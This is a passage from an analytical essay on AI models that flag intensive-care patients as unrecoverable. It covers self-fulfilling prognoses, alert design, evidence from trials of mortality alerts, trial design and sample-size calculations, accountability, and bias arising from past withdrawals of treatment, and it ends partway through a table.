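Doctors did significantly better when shown one recommended treatment than when shown treatments to avoid, though no format differed significantly from having no advice. They often improved on a poor recommendation by choosing a similar treatment, for instance accepting the advice on fluid but adjusting the vasopressors. Some wrote that the recommendation had made them think harder about the patient.

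The two results are consistent if doctors need room to adapt advice. The sepsis doctors had 14 to 16 choices for each patient, while the clinicians in the hotline experiment had two. Withdrawing life support is closer to the hotline case, because a doctor can only keep or remove a ventilator and so cannot partly follow bad advice to remove it. An intermediate option would help, such as the time-limited trial reviewed in *Time-Limited Trials in Intensive Care Medicine* (2025). The team and the patient or a representative agree on a treatment, how long to try it and the goals it should meet, then use the patient's response to inform the next decision. A trial that ends too early could still lead to withdrawal of life support from someone who recovers slowly, so its length has to suit the disease.

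### Showing what colleagues would do

A Dutch system shows how other doctors would probably decide, without predicting recovery. In *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*, Thoral, de Metz and colleagues (2026) first asked intensive-care doctors at two Amsterdam hospitals which criteria mattered. They then invited 75 doctors to judge 25 invented patients each, and 36 completed the task. For each patient, the doctor chose whether to continue life-sustaining treatment, continue it for a one-week trial, or withdraw it.

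From these 900 choices, the researchers estimated how much weight the group gave to 12 criteria, including age, frailty, suffering, expected damage to each organ, and whether the patient would accept future disability. The weights add up to a score *C* for continuing and *T* for a trial, while withdrawal always scores zero. The predicted share of doctors who would continue is

e<sup>*C*</sup> / (e<sup>*C*</sup> + e<sup>*T*</sup> + 1)

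A doctor enters the 12 criteria and sees the predicted shares of colleagues who would continue or withdraw treatment. Green marks the criteria that favour continuing and red those that favour withdrawal, with stronger colours for larger effects. In the published example, the predicted share who would continue is 9%.

Readers can apply the published weights to other patients. Suppose a 70-year-old is deteriorating and slightly frail, and had a life expectancy of over five years before admission. The patient will probably have mild heart trouble and moderate lung and neurological impairment, is not suffering severely, and might accept disability. The shares below are rounded.

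| Patient | Continue | One-week trial | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 31% | 52% | 17% |
| Aged 85 instead of 70 | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Severe neurological impairment expected | 21% | 55% | 24% |
| Would probably not accept disability | 5% | 29% | 67% |

The model predicts that 59% of people would not yet withdraw treatment from the 85-year-old. If the screen highlighted only the 12%, a doctor might think that nearly everyone would withdraw it.

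Schoeffer and colleagues favour showing how experts have judged similar cases, because researchers can observe those judgements directly. The Dutch system has this advantage, and doctors can inspect every weight. But it contains no patient outcomes, so it can't show whether the majority is right. The doctor also enters the expected neurological impairment. If a flag of "unrecoverable" leads the doctor to enter "severe" instead of "moderate", the predicted share of colleagues who favour withdrawal rises from 17% to 24%, which makes them seem to support the flag.

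The invented patients had no diagnosis, and the system leaves out religion, local policy, staffing, bed shortages and earlier family meetings. It also captures a single moment, whereas doctors at the bedside reassess the patient over days. The model's fit is moderate. It assigned a probability of about 45% (geometric mean) to the choice a doctor actually made, compared with 33% for guessing. Doctors may also act differently from how they said they would. The patient's wishes had a large effect on the doctors' choices, but in Turnbull's trial they made little difference to whether doctors would bring up withdrawal. One possible reason is that the Dutch form listed those wishes beside the medical criteria.

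Thoral and colleagues acknowledge that the system may reinforce majority opinion. They think showing percentages instead of advice helps, but "9% would continue" beside a row of red criteria is hard to read as neutral. Professional custom also often determines what counts as futile treatment. If doctors who would have continued change their minds after seeing the 9%, a later survey of the same doctors will find even fewer who would continue, and current custom will become a norm without any new evidence about patients. The bias may not always favour limiting treatment, since members of the public chose withdrawal more often than doctors and nurses did in similar experiments. The system seems safer for starting a team discussion about why colleagues disagree than for showing a figure at a particular patient's bedside.

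### Three alerts for one patient

The following example is invented. A model estimates that a patient has a 12% chance of recovery if full treatment continues, and its developers have set the threshold for an unrecoverable flag at 15%. The patient is also getting worse. The hospital could display any of these alerts:

| Alert | What it invites the clinician to do | How staff could discover a mistake |
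|---|---|---|
| "Unrecoverable" | Stop looking for treatments and discuss withdrawal | The patient recovers, if treatment continues despite the alert |
| "12% chance of recovery if full treatment continues, range 4 to 25%" | Weigh the chance against the burden of treatment and the patient's wishes | More or fewer than 12 in 100 such patients recover on full treatment |
| "Deteriorating on current treatment; review options" | Examine the patient, look for a reversible cause and consider changing treatment | Examination shows that the patient is stable |

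Although "unrecoverable" is worded as a description, it acts as a recommendation to stop treatment because it leaves clinicians little else to do. It is also wrong for about 12 in 100 patients with this estimate. Clinicians cannot see that the developers chose the threshold, or that a threshold of 10% would not have flagged the patient.

The second alert is less misleading and states which treatment it assumes. A doctor who uses 1% as the threshold for continuing would see that even the lower end of the range is above it. Patients might disagree about whether a 12% chance is worth weeks on a ventilator. But the figure may be wrong, and Parikh's oncologists readily adopted the numbers they saw. If the developers counted past withdrawals of treatment as failures to recover, the patient's true chance could be well above 25%.

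The third alert is closest to how Fatemi and colleagues intended their dead-end detector to be used. They warned against using the detector alone to exclude patients from treatment. Staff can check this alert within minutes, but they may learn to ignore it. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues note in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) that clinicians often complain about alerts for problems they already know about. Showing what has changed would help. The design guidelines in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), based on interviews with emergency doctors, include highlighting abnormal results and showing trends over time.

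A hospital should not simply add the third wording to a score that flags patients as unrecoverable. A stable patient can have a poor chance of recovery, and a patient who is rapidly getting worse may have an easily treatable infection. The alert needs a model that detects deterioration, and "options" has to include more treatment as well as less.

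## Testing what the flag does to treatment and survival

To find out whether a flag causes deaths, researchers must compare patients whose doctors saw it with similar patients whose doctors did not. No published trial appears to have done this for a model that marks intensive-care patients as unrecoverable. The closest evidence comes from studies of early computer predictions, prompts that asked clinicians to record a prognosis, and notices telling doctors that a patient was at high risk of death. These studies involved real patients rather than the written cases that Parikh and colleagues used, but most measured discussions and paperwork more carefully than survival.

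### Head injuries and the SUPPORT trial

Murray and colleagues (1993), in *Does prediction of outcome alter patient management?*, studied 1,025 patients with severe head injuries in four neurosurgical units. Over three phases, they compared care with and without a computer's prediction of each patient's outcome. When doctors had the predictions, they used intensive measures 39% less in the patients predicted to do worst and used some treatments more often in patients predicted to do well. The researchers detected no overall change in outcomes.

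The predictions probably influenced care, because a general drift towards more or less treatment would be unlikely to move the two groups in opposite directions. But nobody assigned the predictions at random, so practice may have changed for other reasons. The unchanged overall outcome is harder to interpret, because extra treatment may have saved some patients with a good prognosis while others lost a chance of recovery, leaving the total the same.

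A much larger trial two years later found almost no effect. *A Controlled Trial to Improve Care for Seriously Ill Hospitalized Patients* (1995), usually called SUPPORT, covered 4,804 patients at five American teaching hospitals. Doctors in one group received a statistical model's estimates of patients' survival, and a trained nurse encouraged discussion of patients' wishes. Do-not-resuscitate orders came no earlier than in the comparison group, and patients who died had spent just as many days in intensive care, in a coma or on a ventilator.

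SUPPORT is good evidence that doctors don't automatically limit treatment when they receive a prognosis. However, about half of its patients survived for six months, so many of the estimates must have shown a reasonable chance of survival. The trial is weaker evidence about patients with almost no predicted chance of survival, the group in which Murray and colleagues saw treatment fall.

### Prompts that asked for the clinician's own prognosis

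*Nudging clinicians to promote serious illness communication for critically ill patients* (Courtright, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested two prompts in the electronic record, neither of which contained an AI prediction. One asked clinicians to enter their own prognosis for how well the patient would function in six months. The other asked whether they had offered comfort-focused treatment and, if not, why not.

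The trial, PONDER-ICU, covered 3,500 hospital stays by adults with chronic serious illness who had been on a ventilator for at least 48 hours. It had a stepped-wedge design, in which hospitals move from usual care to the intervention at different, randomly assigned times. Under usual care, 7.3% of patients were discharged to hospice, compared with 10.9% with the comfort-care prompt and 8.9% with both prompts. Comfort-care orders came after 3.6 days with the comfort-care prompt and 4.5 days under usual care. Hospital deaths did not differ detectably between any prompt and usual care.

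Chance could explain some of these changes. The researchers compared three versions of the intervention with usual care on 22 secondary outcomes, making 66 comparisons. If the prompts had no effect, about three comparisons would reach the usual 5% threshold by chance, which is roughly how many did. But the changes were in the direction one would expect from a prompt to offer comfort care, so they are probably not all accidental.

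The prompt that asked only for a prognosis had no detectable effect on any of the 22 outcomes. Turnbull's experiment had suggested that writing down a prognosis makes doctors more willing to raise withdrawal, but PONDER-ICU did not confirm this in practice. This suggests that if a flag also prompts doctors to offer comfort care, that prompt may influence treatment more than the prognosis does.

The trial also shows why hospital mortality is a poor measure of harm. A patient discharged to hospice care usually dies in a hospice or at home, and the hospital's figures do not include that death.

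### Notices from mortality models

Most machine-learning notices have gone to doctors on ordinary wards or in cancer clinics, with a request to discuss the patient's wishes. Ma, Kilpatrick and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Prognostic Notifications on Inpatient Advance Care Planning*, randomised 70 hospital doctors who cared for 314 high-risk patients. Doctors in one group received an email and a page when a model predicted that a patient had a high risk of death. They documented a conversation about future care with 34.7% of their high-risk patients, compared with 19.6% in the other group.

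When Ma and colleagues counted conversations documented by any clinician, the rates were 52.8% and 42.8%, a difference that chance could explain. Some of the apparent effect may therefore have come from a change in who held the conversations. The trial's listed outcomes included length of stay and discharge to hospice, but not death.

*Advanced Care Planning for Hospitalized Patients Following Clinician Notification of Patient Mortality* (Chi, Kim and colleagues, 2023) measured deaths. A researcher messaged doctors at one community hospital in St Louis about patients with a high predicted risk of death or hospice care within 30 days. The study excluded intensive-care patients and anyone who already had documented limits on their treatment. It compared 168 patients with matched patients at three nearby hospitals.

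| | Doctor received a message | No message |
|---|---|---|
| Documented discussion of goals | 100 (60%) | 27 (16%) |
| Palliative care note | 49 (29%) | 6 (4%) |
| Limits on resuscitation or other treatment at discharge | 33 (20%) | 12 (7%) |
| Comfort care or hospice at discharge | 3 (2%) | 4 (2%) |
| Died within 30 days of admission | 11 (7%) | 18 (11%) |

The apparently large increase in treatment limits may not be due to the messages, because the hospital that sent them was already recording limits more often before the study. After adjusting for that difference, Chi and colleagues found no detectable effect on code status (odds ratio 1.04, 95% interval 0.30 to 3.95). The odds ratio for death was 0.40 (interval 0.08 to 1.92), so the data are compatible with anything from a 92% reduction in the odds of death to a near doubling.

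A smaller pilot study, *Using Electronic Health Record Mortality Data to Promote Goals-of-Care Discussions* (Mahendraker, Gutierrez-Asis and colleagues, 2024), had similar results. It compared 42 patients whose doctors received a mortality alert with 42 earlier patients. Nine patients in the alert group had a do-not-resuscitate order at discharge, compared with three in the earlier group. Nine in the alert group died, compared with 12 in the earlier group. Neither difference was statistically significant. The doctors agreed that all 42 patients in the alert group were at risk, although they rated the risk as mild for 17.

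Whether doctors believe the alert seems to matter. In *We want them to trust us, but can we trust them?*, Saleska, Van Vleck and colleagues found many more code status changes and palliative care referrals when doctors agreed with a mortality alert. The analysis was retrospective, so the doctors may have agreed more often about patients whose treatment they would have limited anyway. The doctors' judgement did not meaningfully improve the model's predictions.

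Other notices have had little visible effect. The University of Missouri introduced an alert in its medical intensive care unit and then throughout the hospital. *A Machine Learning-Based Clinical Decision Support System to Improve End-of-Life Care* (2025) compares the 16 weeks before each launch with the 43 weeks after it, and finds no increase in palliative consultations or do-not-resuscitate orders. The university withdrew the model after 16 months. It had ranked patients much less accurately than during development, so the result does not show how staff would respond to a model they had reason to trust.

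ReachMD describes MARS-ED, a randomised trial in which emergency doctors saw a mortality score that predicted death better than they did. The score differed from the doctors' expectations in about half of cases, yet hospital and intensive-care admissions were similar whether or not doctors saw it. The trial was too small to show whether the score affected most clinical outcomes.

### Outcomes that can improve when patients die

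*Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest trial of mortality notices, a stepped-wedge trial with 20,506 cancer patients at nine clinics. Clinicians received weekly lists of patients with at least a 10% predicted risk of death within six months, reminders on the morning of each visit, and emails comparing them with their peers. Conversations about serious illness rose from 3.4% to 13.5% of visits by high-risk patients. Among patients who died, the share who had received chemotherapy or immunotherapy in their last 14 days fell from 10.4% to 7.5%.

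Many specialists regard less treatment in the last two weeks of life as better care, and often it is. But the measure covers only people who died, so it can improve when more patients die. Suppose 100 patients die, ten of whom had late chemotherapy. If a notice wrongly leads doctors to stop treating 20 others who would have lived, and they die without late chemotherapy, the rate falls from 10% to 8.3% (10 in 120).

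Nothing in the trial suggests this happened, but its end-of-life measures could not have detected it, and Manz and colleagues did not compare survival. About 65% of the high-risk patients were still alive at the end of follow-up. The size of the fall in late treatment is also uncertain. The raw figures imply about 30% lower odds and the adjusted analysis 75% lower odds, and only 24 patients in the control period had received late treatment.

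Readmission rates have a similar weakness, because they can fall when patients die sooner. Mayo Clinic ran a stepped-wedge trial in 12 nursing units to test a tool that recommended palliative consultations. HIT Consultant (2026) reports that timely referrals rose 44% and readmissions within 90 days fell 28%. Good palliative care can also keep people out of hospital, so a fall in readmissions has to be interpreted alongside the number of deaths.

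A 2026 review by Hou and colleagues, summarised in *Automated EHR Alerts Strengthen Palliative Care Access*, found that automated palliative alerts had stronger effects on consultations and documentation than on hospice use or intensive-care admission. The alerts clearly can change what doctors discuss, but the evidence that they change treatment is weaker. None of these studies could detect a moderate rise in deaths.

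### Alerts that bring more treatment

A prediction of death can also lead doctors to treat patients more intensively. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a randomised trial with 39 doctors and 15,965 hospital patients. A model used each patient's heart tracing to estimate their risk of death and, in the alert group, warned the doctor if the risk was high. Patients with high-risk tracings received more intensive care in the alert group than in the control group.

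Within 90 days, 3.6% of the alert group died, compared with 4.3% of the control group. Most of the benefit was in patients with high-risk tracings, whose death rate was about 31% lower with the alert. The researchers have not fully explained how the alert helped, but random assignment makes it reasonable to conclude that it reduced deaths. The same kind of prediction can therefore save lives or threaten them, depending on whether doctors respond with more treatment or less.

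Early-warning systems on general wards typically alert a rapid response team, a group with critical-care skills that can examine the patient and start treatment at once. NEJM Journal Watch describes a cluster-randomised trial of CONCERN, a system that learns from how nurses document their patients. The trial covered 74 hospital units and about 60,000 admissions. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in units that used the system and 0.95% in the others, a difference of one death for every 250 patients.

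A 2026 study by Nahass, Hanna and colleagues followed 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 American hospitals. Rutgers Health reported in *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* that the death rate fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the hospitals introduced automatic alerts based on the Epic Deterioration Index. Rapid response teams saw 37.5% of these patients, up from 25.3%.

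The increase in team visits makes a real benefit plausible, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the alert's effect from that of other changes. The hospitals also trained staff and reorganised their response, and the researchers attribute the result to all of these changes together. The odds of death fell by 24%, or by 18% after adjusting for differences between the patients. Earlier discharge to hospices could explain some of the remaining fall, since the study counted deaths in hospital.

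A Korean study of a model that predicts cardiac arrest provides much weaker evidence of causation. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,409 admissions in which staff reassessed or treated the patient within 24 hours of an alert with 1,497 in which they did not. Mortality was 1.70% in the first group and 2.74% in the second. But both groups had alerts, so the study compares patients by whether staff responded promptly, not by whether the model flagged them. Many of the patients without a response had also been admitted when the response team was off duty.

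The survival analysis adds another bias. Park and colleagues started the clock at the response for one group and at the alert for the other. Patients had to survive until someone responded to enter the response group, so deaths before a response could count only against the other group. The study also excluded patients with do-not-resuscitate orders and those who discontinued treatment, so it can't show whether alerts lead to treatment limits. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the protocol for a randomised trial in which hospitals will adopt such a system in steps.

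A regression discontinuity design, which uses the alert's own threshold, lies between these extremes. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) applies this design to 9,938 patients at one hospital. Patients whose scores are just above or just below the threshold should be almost equally ill, but only those above it trigger the alert, so a sudden change in outcomes at the threshold is probably due to the alert. A combined outcome of rapid response calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests fell by 10.4 percentage points at the threshold. Measured patient characteristics did not jump there, which supports a causal reading. The combined outcome did not include deaths from other causes.

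The overall evidence is less impressive than the best of these results. *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations* (2026), an overview of reviews, reports mixed evidence on mortality and notes that most of the studies in one favourable meta-analysis were not randomised.

### Designing the missing trial

A trial of an unrecoverable flag should randomise units or clinicians instead of individual patients. A doctor who has seen the flag on several patients may start to treat similar patients differently even when no flag appears. In the trial by Manz and colleagues, conversations increased from 0.9% to 3.0% of visits among patients the model had not marked as high-risk, though the emails about peers may explain some of that increase. Randomising clinicians gives more clusters to compare, but units are the safer choice for decisions about life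 support because several doctors usually share responsibility for an intensive-care patient.

The model has to run in both arms, with its output hidden in one. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a non-randomised study that did something similar, suppressing a deterioration alert in some units. The trial can compare patients above the threshold in both arms, following each patient from the moment they first cross it. The analysis keeps patients in their original arm even if they move to another unit, and regardless of how staff respond to the flag. The model and the threshold must not change during the trial, because retraining could carry the effects of one arm's decisions into the predictions for both.

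The researchers also need to record what happens between the flag and the outcome:

- the organ support each patient receives every day, and treatments that staff decide not to start
- the time from the flag to the first treatment limitation and to any withdrawal, with the reason
- whether staff had limited treatment before the flag appeared
- survival, consciousness and independence at six and twelve months, judged by someone who does not know the patient's arm

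Follow-up has to last for months because a flag can bring forward a death that was coming anyway. Suppose each arm has 1,000 flagged patients, with these numbers of deaths:

| | After two weeks | After six months |
|---|---|---|
| Flag hidden | 600 | 800 |
| Flag shown, and deaths only come sooner | 700 | 800 |
| Flag shown, and some patients lose a chance of survival | 700 | 850 |

The two possible effects of showing the flag look identical at two weeks but differ by 50 deaths by six months. In Mertens's terms, patients like Avery account for the early gap in the second row, while the third row also includes patients like Blake. Measuring consciousness and independence shows how many of the 50 would have had a recovery they might have valued.

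Doctors will withdraw treatment in the control arm too, for their own reasons, so the trial measures the effect of adding the flag to existing practice. It can't establish how often the flag is wrong, because that still requires outcomes from patients whose treatment continued. A higher AUC in one arm would not show that patients in that arm were better off.

If a hospital has already switched a flag on, researchers could use a regression discontinuity analysis instead. If the flag appears below a 15% predicted chance of recovery, for example, they could compare withdrawal of treatment and later survival between patients with predicted chances of 14% and 16%. This works best if clinicians see only the flag, because a displayed probability would influence them on both sides of the threshold. It also needs many patients close to the threshold, and the result may not apply to those far below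 it.

### How many patients the trial needs

Suppose 80% of flagged patients die when the flag is hidden, and the trial should be able to detect a rise to 85%. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number of patients in each arm is

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)²

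where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two death rates. The number 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which combines the significance level and the chance of detection. Here the formula gives 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or about 900 patients per arm. The same formula gives very different answers for other questions.

| Change to detect | Patients per arm |
|---|---|
| Deaths among flagged patients rise from 80% to 85% | 900 |
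| Deaths among flagged patients rise from 80% to 82% | 6,000 |
| Deaths among all patients rise from 15% to 15.25% | 322,000 |
| Withdrawals among flagged patients rise from 60% to 75% | 150 |
| Recoveries among flagged patients fall from 1.2% to 0.75% | 7,500 |

The third row shows the same harm as the first, but measured across everyone in the unit when the model flags 5% of patients. A rise of five points among the flagged patients becomes a quarter of a point overall, which almost no trial could detect. Researchers can keep the trial to a feasible size only if they identify the flagged patients in both arms.

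The last two rows describe a more accurate flag. Suppose 3% of flagged patients would recover if treatment continued, and doctors withdraw treatment without regard to which patients those are. If withdrawals rise from 60% to 75%, recoveries fall from 12 to 7.5 per 1,000 flagged patients. A trial with 150 patients per arm could detect the rise in withdrawals, but detecting the fall in recoveries would take 7,500 per arm.

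A smaller trial is therefore still worth running. If it finds 150 extra withdrawals of treatment per 1,000 flagged patients, the researchers can multiply that number by the chance of recovery on continued treatment, estimated elsewhere at 3%, to get the likely number of lost recoveries. The 3% estimate is the weak point, and the patients affected by the extra withdrawals may also have better or worse prospects than average.

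All these numbers assume that patients' outcomes are independent. Patients in the same unit share staff and local customs, so each additional patient from that unit adds less information. To allow for this, researchers multiply the sample by

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the number of flagged patients per unit and *ρ* measures how much more alike patients in one unit are than patients in different units. With 30 flagged patients per unit and *ρ* at 0.02, the 900 becomes about 1,430 per arm, from 48 units. With *ρ* at 0.05, it becomes about 2,200, from 74 units. Since hospitals vary widely in how often they limit treatment, the higher figure may be more realistic. If a model flags 5% of admissions, even the lower figure requires about 57,000 admissions across both arms.

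### What the null results can rule out

By this standard, none of the null results is much evidence against an increase in deaths. If a fifth of Murray's 1,025 patients were in the group predicted to do worst, and doctors saw the predictions for half of those, there would be about 100 patients to compare in each arm. If 80% died when doctors did not see the predictions, the study could reliably have detected only a rise to about 93% or more. The 39% fall in intensive measures may have caused deaths that a study of this size would miss, or it may have spared dying patients treatment that could not help them.

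PONDER-ICU was larger, but it divided its patients among four conditions, or about 875 patients each if the groups were equal. With hospital mortality near 36%, the smallest rise in mortality the trial could reliably detect would be about 6.5 percentage points if clustering had no effect, and clustering makes that minimum larger. SUPPORT had more patients than either study, but its main outcomes concerned communication and care before death, and it did not single out patients whom a model had predicted would not recover.

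A future trial should state in advance how large an increase in deaths would be unacceptable, and report whether its results rule out an increase that large. A trial can find no significant difference and still not rule it out. If exactly 80% of patients died in both arms of a trial with 900 flagged patients per arm, the 95% confidence interval would still include an increase of up to 37 deaths per 1,000 patients.

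Trials on the necessary scale are possible. A registry entry reproduced by Syfrah describes a planned trial of palliative care at 48 American hospitals, with more than 78,000 patients whose predicted risk of death within a year is at least 70%. Three equal arms would have about 26,000 patients each. If *ρ* were only 0.01, clustering would leave each arm with as much information as about 1,500 independent patients, enough to detect a difference in death rates of roughly five percentage points. But the mortality score selects patients in every arm, so the trial will test ways of providing palliative care, not the effect of showing doctors the score.

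## Deciding whether the system may be used, and who answers for it

A hospital considering a system that flags patients as unrecoverable has to decide without a trial showing how such flags affect survival. It also faces an older ethical dispute about whether doctors should act on a prognosis that nobody can check afterwards.

### Acting on a prognosis that nobody can check

The direct way to test a poor prognosis is to keep treating the patient. If the prognosis was right, the patient ends up in the state that they and their family wanted to avoid. Mertens and colleagues worry about hidden errors, but they accept that continuing treatment for this reason would not benefit the patient and might well do harm. They think good care often requires acting on the prognosis, even though doing so makes it self-fulfilling.

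*Harming patients by provision of intensive care treatment* argues against offering every critically ill patient even a time-limited trial of intensive care. If the chance of survival is 5%, 95 of 100 such patients will die anyway, after treatment that may have deprived them of a good death. *Should Clinically Assisted Hydration and Nutrition Ever Be Withdrawn for a Neonate* describes a related argument by Dominic Wilkinson about newborns. He would permit withdrawal even from some infants whose lives would probably be slightly better than not living, because prolonging a life not worth living may be worse than losing a restricted but worthwhile one.

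These arguments hold only if the prognosis is roughly right. A 5% estimate may be far too low if it comes from records in which staff usually stopped treatment, and it often takes a long time to know how severe a newborn's impairment will be. Patients may also weigh the burdens differently from their doctors. According to *Medical futility and its challenges*, critically ill people are more likely than healthy people to choose treatments with little potential benefit, and many patients and families think a 1% chance is much better than none.

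The strongest objection to acting on such a prognosis is that its errors repeat. A mistaken withdrawal of life support deprives one patient of a chance of recovery, but if the mistake never comes to light, doctors will misjudge later patients with the same test result. Mertens and colleagues add that people tend to care more about avoiding a great harm than about gaining a comparable benefit, which favours withdrawal in coma care. The reply is that keeping someone on a ventilator against their wishes is not an acceptable way to collect data, and that researchers can learn from places where withdrawal is rare.

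Both sides can be right. A doctor can reasonably stop treatment that the patient would have refused, and a researcher can still decline to count the death as evidence that the prognosis was correct. Mertens and colleagues see a moral failing only when the decision-makers do not acknowledge that they settled an uncertain outcome.

The argument from necessity shows that doctors must sometimes act on an uncertain prognosis, but not that they need a model to produce one. A committee should therefore ask whether the flag improves on the prognoses doctors would make without it.

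### How accountability fails

*Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* (King and Mertens, 2023) argues that the main problem with self-fulfilling predictions, apart from the harm they may cause, is that people lose the signals that would normally alert them to a mistake.

In one thought experiment, two police captains receive daily forecasts of where crime will be high, but a software bug has made the forecasts essentially random. One captain sends extra officers to the predicted places, where they record more crime, so the forecasts seem accurate. The other only changes which officers patrol those places, and after a month she can see that the forecasts don't work. The first captain may have checked her results just as carefully and still been misled.

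It can also be hard to find anyone who can explain why the outcome happened. People often make what King and Mertens call a process mistake, treating something as fixed and predictable when their own actions affect it. Developers can then say they only made a prediction, and users can say they only responded to what was going to happen anyway. The problem gets worse when an organisation separates the people who build a model from those who use it.

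Coma care differs from most of their examples because nobody has to be mistaken at the start. Everyone knows that withdrawing life support will lead to death, and the aim is to spare the patient something worse. But if every patient with a certain test result has died after withdrawal, doctors may later become more confident in the test, even though those deaths provide no evidence about its quality.

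King and Mertens describe two feedback loops that can follow. In a credibility loop, the predictions stay the same but people trust them more and rely on them more widely. In an outcome loop, the results also become data for new predictions, as when developers retrain a model. Freezing the model therefore stops only the outcome loop. Even if the software doesn't change, doctors might at first use a flag to confirm a decision they had nearly made, and a year later start the discussion because of it.

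Prince and colleagues insist that doctors or courts keep final responsibility for these decisions. A review by de Lazzaro, Barletta and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care*, says that AI has no legal autonomy and that responsibility depends on the jurisdiction, the system's intended use and the degree of human oversight. The law on withdrawing treatment also varies. According to Prince and colleagues, a doctor in Texas may withdraw treatment judged futile after consulting an ethics committee, whereas Canada prohibits doctors from unilaterally withdrawing potentially life-sustaining treatment.

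Dividing responsibility among developers, the hospital and the bedside doctor would be more workable, because a doctor who sees only one patient at a time cannot solve the problem alone. Developers would answer for how they counted treatment withdrawals in the data, and the hospital for the threshold, the wording and the pattern of decisions across patients. The doctor would answer for whether the prognosis makes sense for this patient. Someone also needs to oversee the whole process, as King and Mertens recommend, though they admit there is no quick fix.

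### Rules for research on coma prognosis

Mertens and colleagues propose three guidelines for researchers who develop prognostic tests, and want peer reviewers to apply them as well.

Researchers should allow for errors in the older tests that doctors relied on during the study. Suppose 1,000 patients would recover if treatment continued. At the estimated 7.7% error rate, the nerve-stimulation test wrongly indicates a poor outcome for 77 of them, and staff withdraw their treatment. A new test flags none of the 923 who recover, so its measured false-positive rate is zero. Its true rate could be anywhere from zero to 7.7%, depending on how many of the 77 it would also have flagged.

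Researchers should also hide the new test's results from the treating staff whenever possible. In a review that Mertens and colleagues cite, only 9 of 73 studies reported doing so. Hiding results can conflict with good care, because the EEG recordings used by a prognostic model may also reveal seizures that need treatment. If doctors ask for the hidden data, Mertens and colleagues would remove that patient from the study, or at least report what the doctors saw. Removing these patients could bias the study toward easier cases, since doctors probably ask for extra results when a case is unclear. Reporting the results with and without these patients would be more informative.

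Developers should ideally not train new models on data that current tests have influenced. If they must, they should say so clearly and discuss how to limit the problem. Following this rule could leave very little data, so Mertens and colleagues suggest working with researchers in countries where withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment is uncommon or prohibited. They warn that patients there may do worse for other reasons, such as scarce resources or shorter attempts at resuscitation.

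### Can the patient recover, and is it worth it?

Disputes about futile treatment often mix the factual question of whether a patient can recover with the value question of whether the chance of recovery is worth the treatment to that patient. A model can help answer the factual question if it estimates what would happen with continued treatment.

A simple calculation separates the two. Let *p* be the chance of recovery, *B* the value the patient places on recovering, and *H* the burden of going through more treatment and dying anyway, both compared with stopping now. Continuing is worthwhile for the patient if

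*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*, or equivalently *p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*)

If recovery matters 99 times as much to the patient as avoiding the burden, the threshold is 1%. If it matters four times as much, the threshold is 20%. With a 5% chance of recovery, the first patient would want to continue and the second would not. The model can estimate *p*, but the weights for recovery (*B*) and burden (*H*) have to come from the patient. The calculation also leaves out the possibility of survival in a state the patient would find unacceptable, and including it would raise the threshold.

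Choosing which outcome a model predicts can also involve a value judgement. In the German coma study, a "poor outcome" included some people who were awake but severely disabled. A model trained on that outcome would classify their survival as poor, whether or not they saw it that way. Separate predictions for death, unconsciousness and disability would let the patient or family make that judgement.

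Prince and colleagues consider how AI could help with such disputes, for example by providing better prognoses or setting out where the family and the doctors agree and disagree. For patients who can't speak for themselves, they discuss a "personalized patient preference predictor", a hypothetical model trained on information about the individual patient. Relatives and other surrogates get patients' wishes wrong in a third to a half of cases, so there is room for improvement. But about 30% of patients change their preferences about end-of-life care over time, and Prince and colleagues don't want a predicted preference to settle the decision.

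They also point out that doctors sometimes tell patients that treatment is futile when they are stopping it mainly because of its cost. Flagging a patient as unrecoverable could make this harder to notice. In the ECMO example, a hospital might refuse ECMO because machines are scarce, but tell the family that a computer predicted the patient would not recover.

Their main condition is that AI should be at least as accurate as current practice, though they say accuracy alone is not enough. This is a sensible minimum, but a hospital can check it only in patients whose treatment continued.

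### Giving less weight to influenced outcomes

Prince and colleagues propose giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, but they leave developers to choose the weight. In the earlier example of 400 patients with the same bad sign, staff withdrew treatment from 360, who all died, and ten of the other 40 recovered. If each withdrawal has weight *w*, the estimated chance of recovery is 10 / (40 + 360*w*).

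| Weight of each withdrawal | Estimated recovery |
|---|---|
| 1 (same as other patients) | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 4.5% |
| 0.1 | 13.2% |
| 0 (excluded) | 25% |

A weight of 0.1 gives the same answer as assuming that about 12% of the 360 would have recovered. The records don't support that assumption over any other, so a developer who uses this method should report results for several weights.

Prince and colleagues think that such safeguards could make an AI system no more problematic than the self-fulfilling prognoses doctors already make. That is a low standard for an unrecoverable flag, since much of the problem began with doctors' own prognoses. Their suggestion to look for patients who received treatment despite a poor prediction is more useful, because those patients can show that the prediction was wrong.

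### When past undertreatment becomes a poor prognosis

Withdrawal of treatment is associated with insurance status, as noted in the review of brain-injury trials. Suppose a hospital has treated 1,000 insured and 1,000 uninsured patients with the same illness and prospects. Staff withdrew treatment more often from the uninsured patients, without regard to their individual chances. Of the patients whose treatment was withdrawn, 2% survived.

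| | Insured | Uninsured |
|---|---|---|
| Survival if treatment continues for everyone | 20% | 20% |
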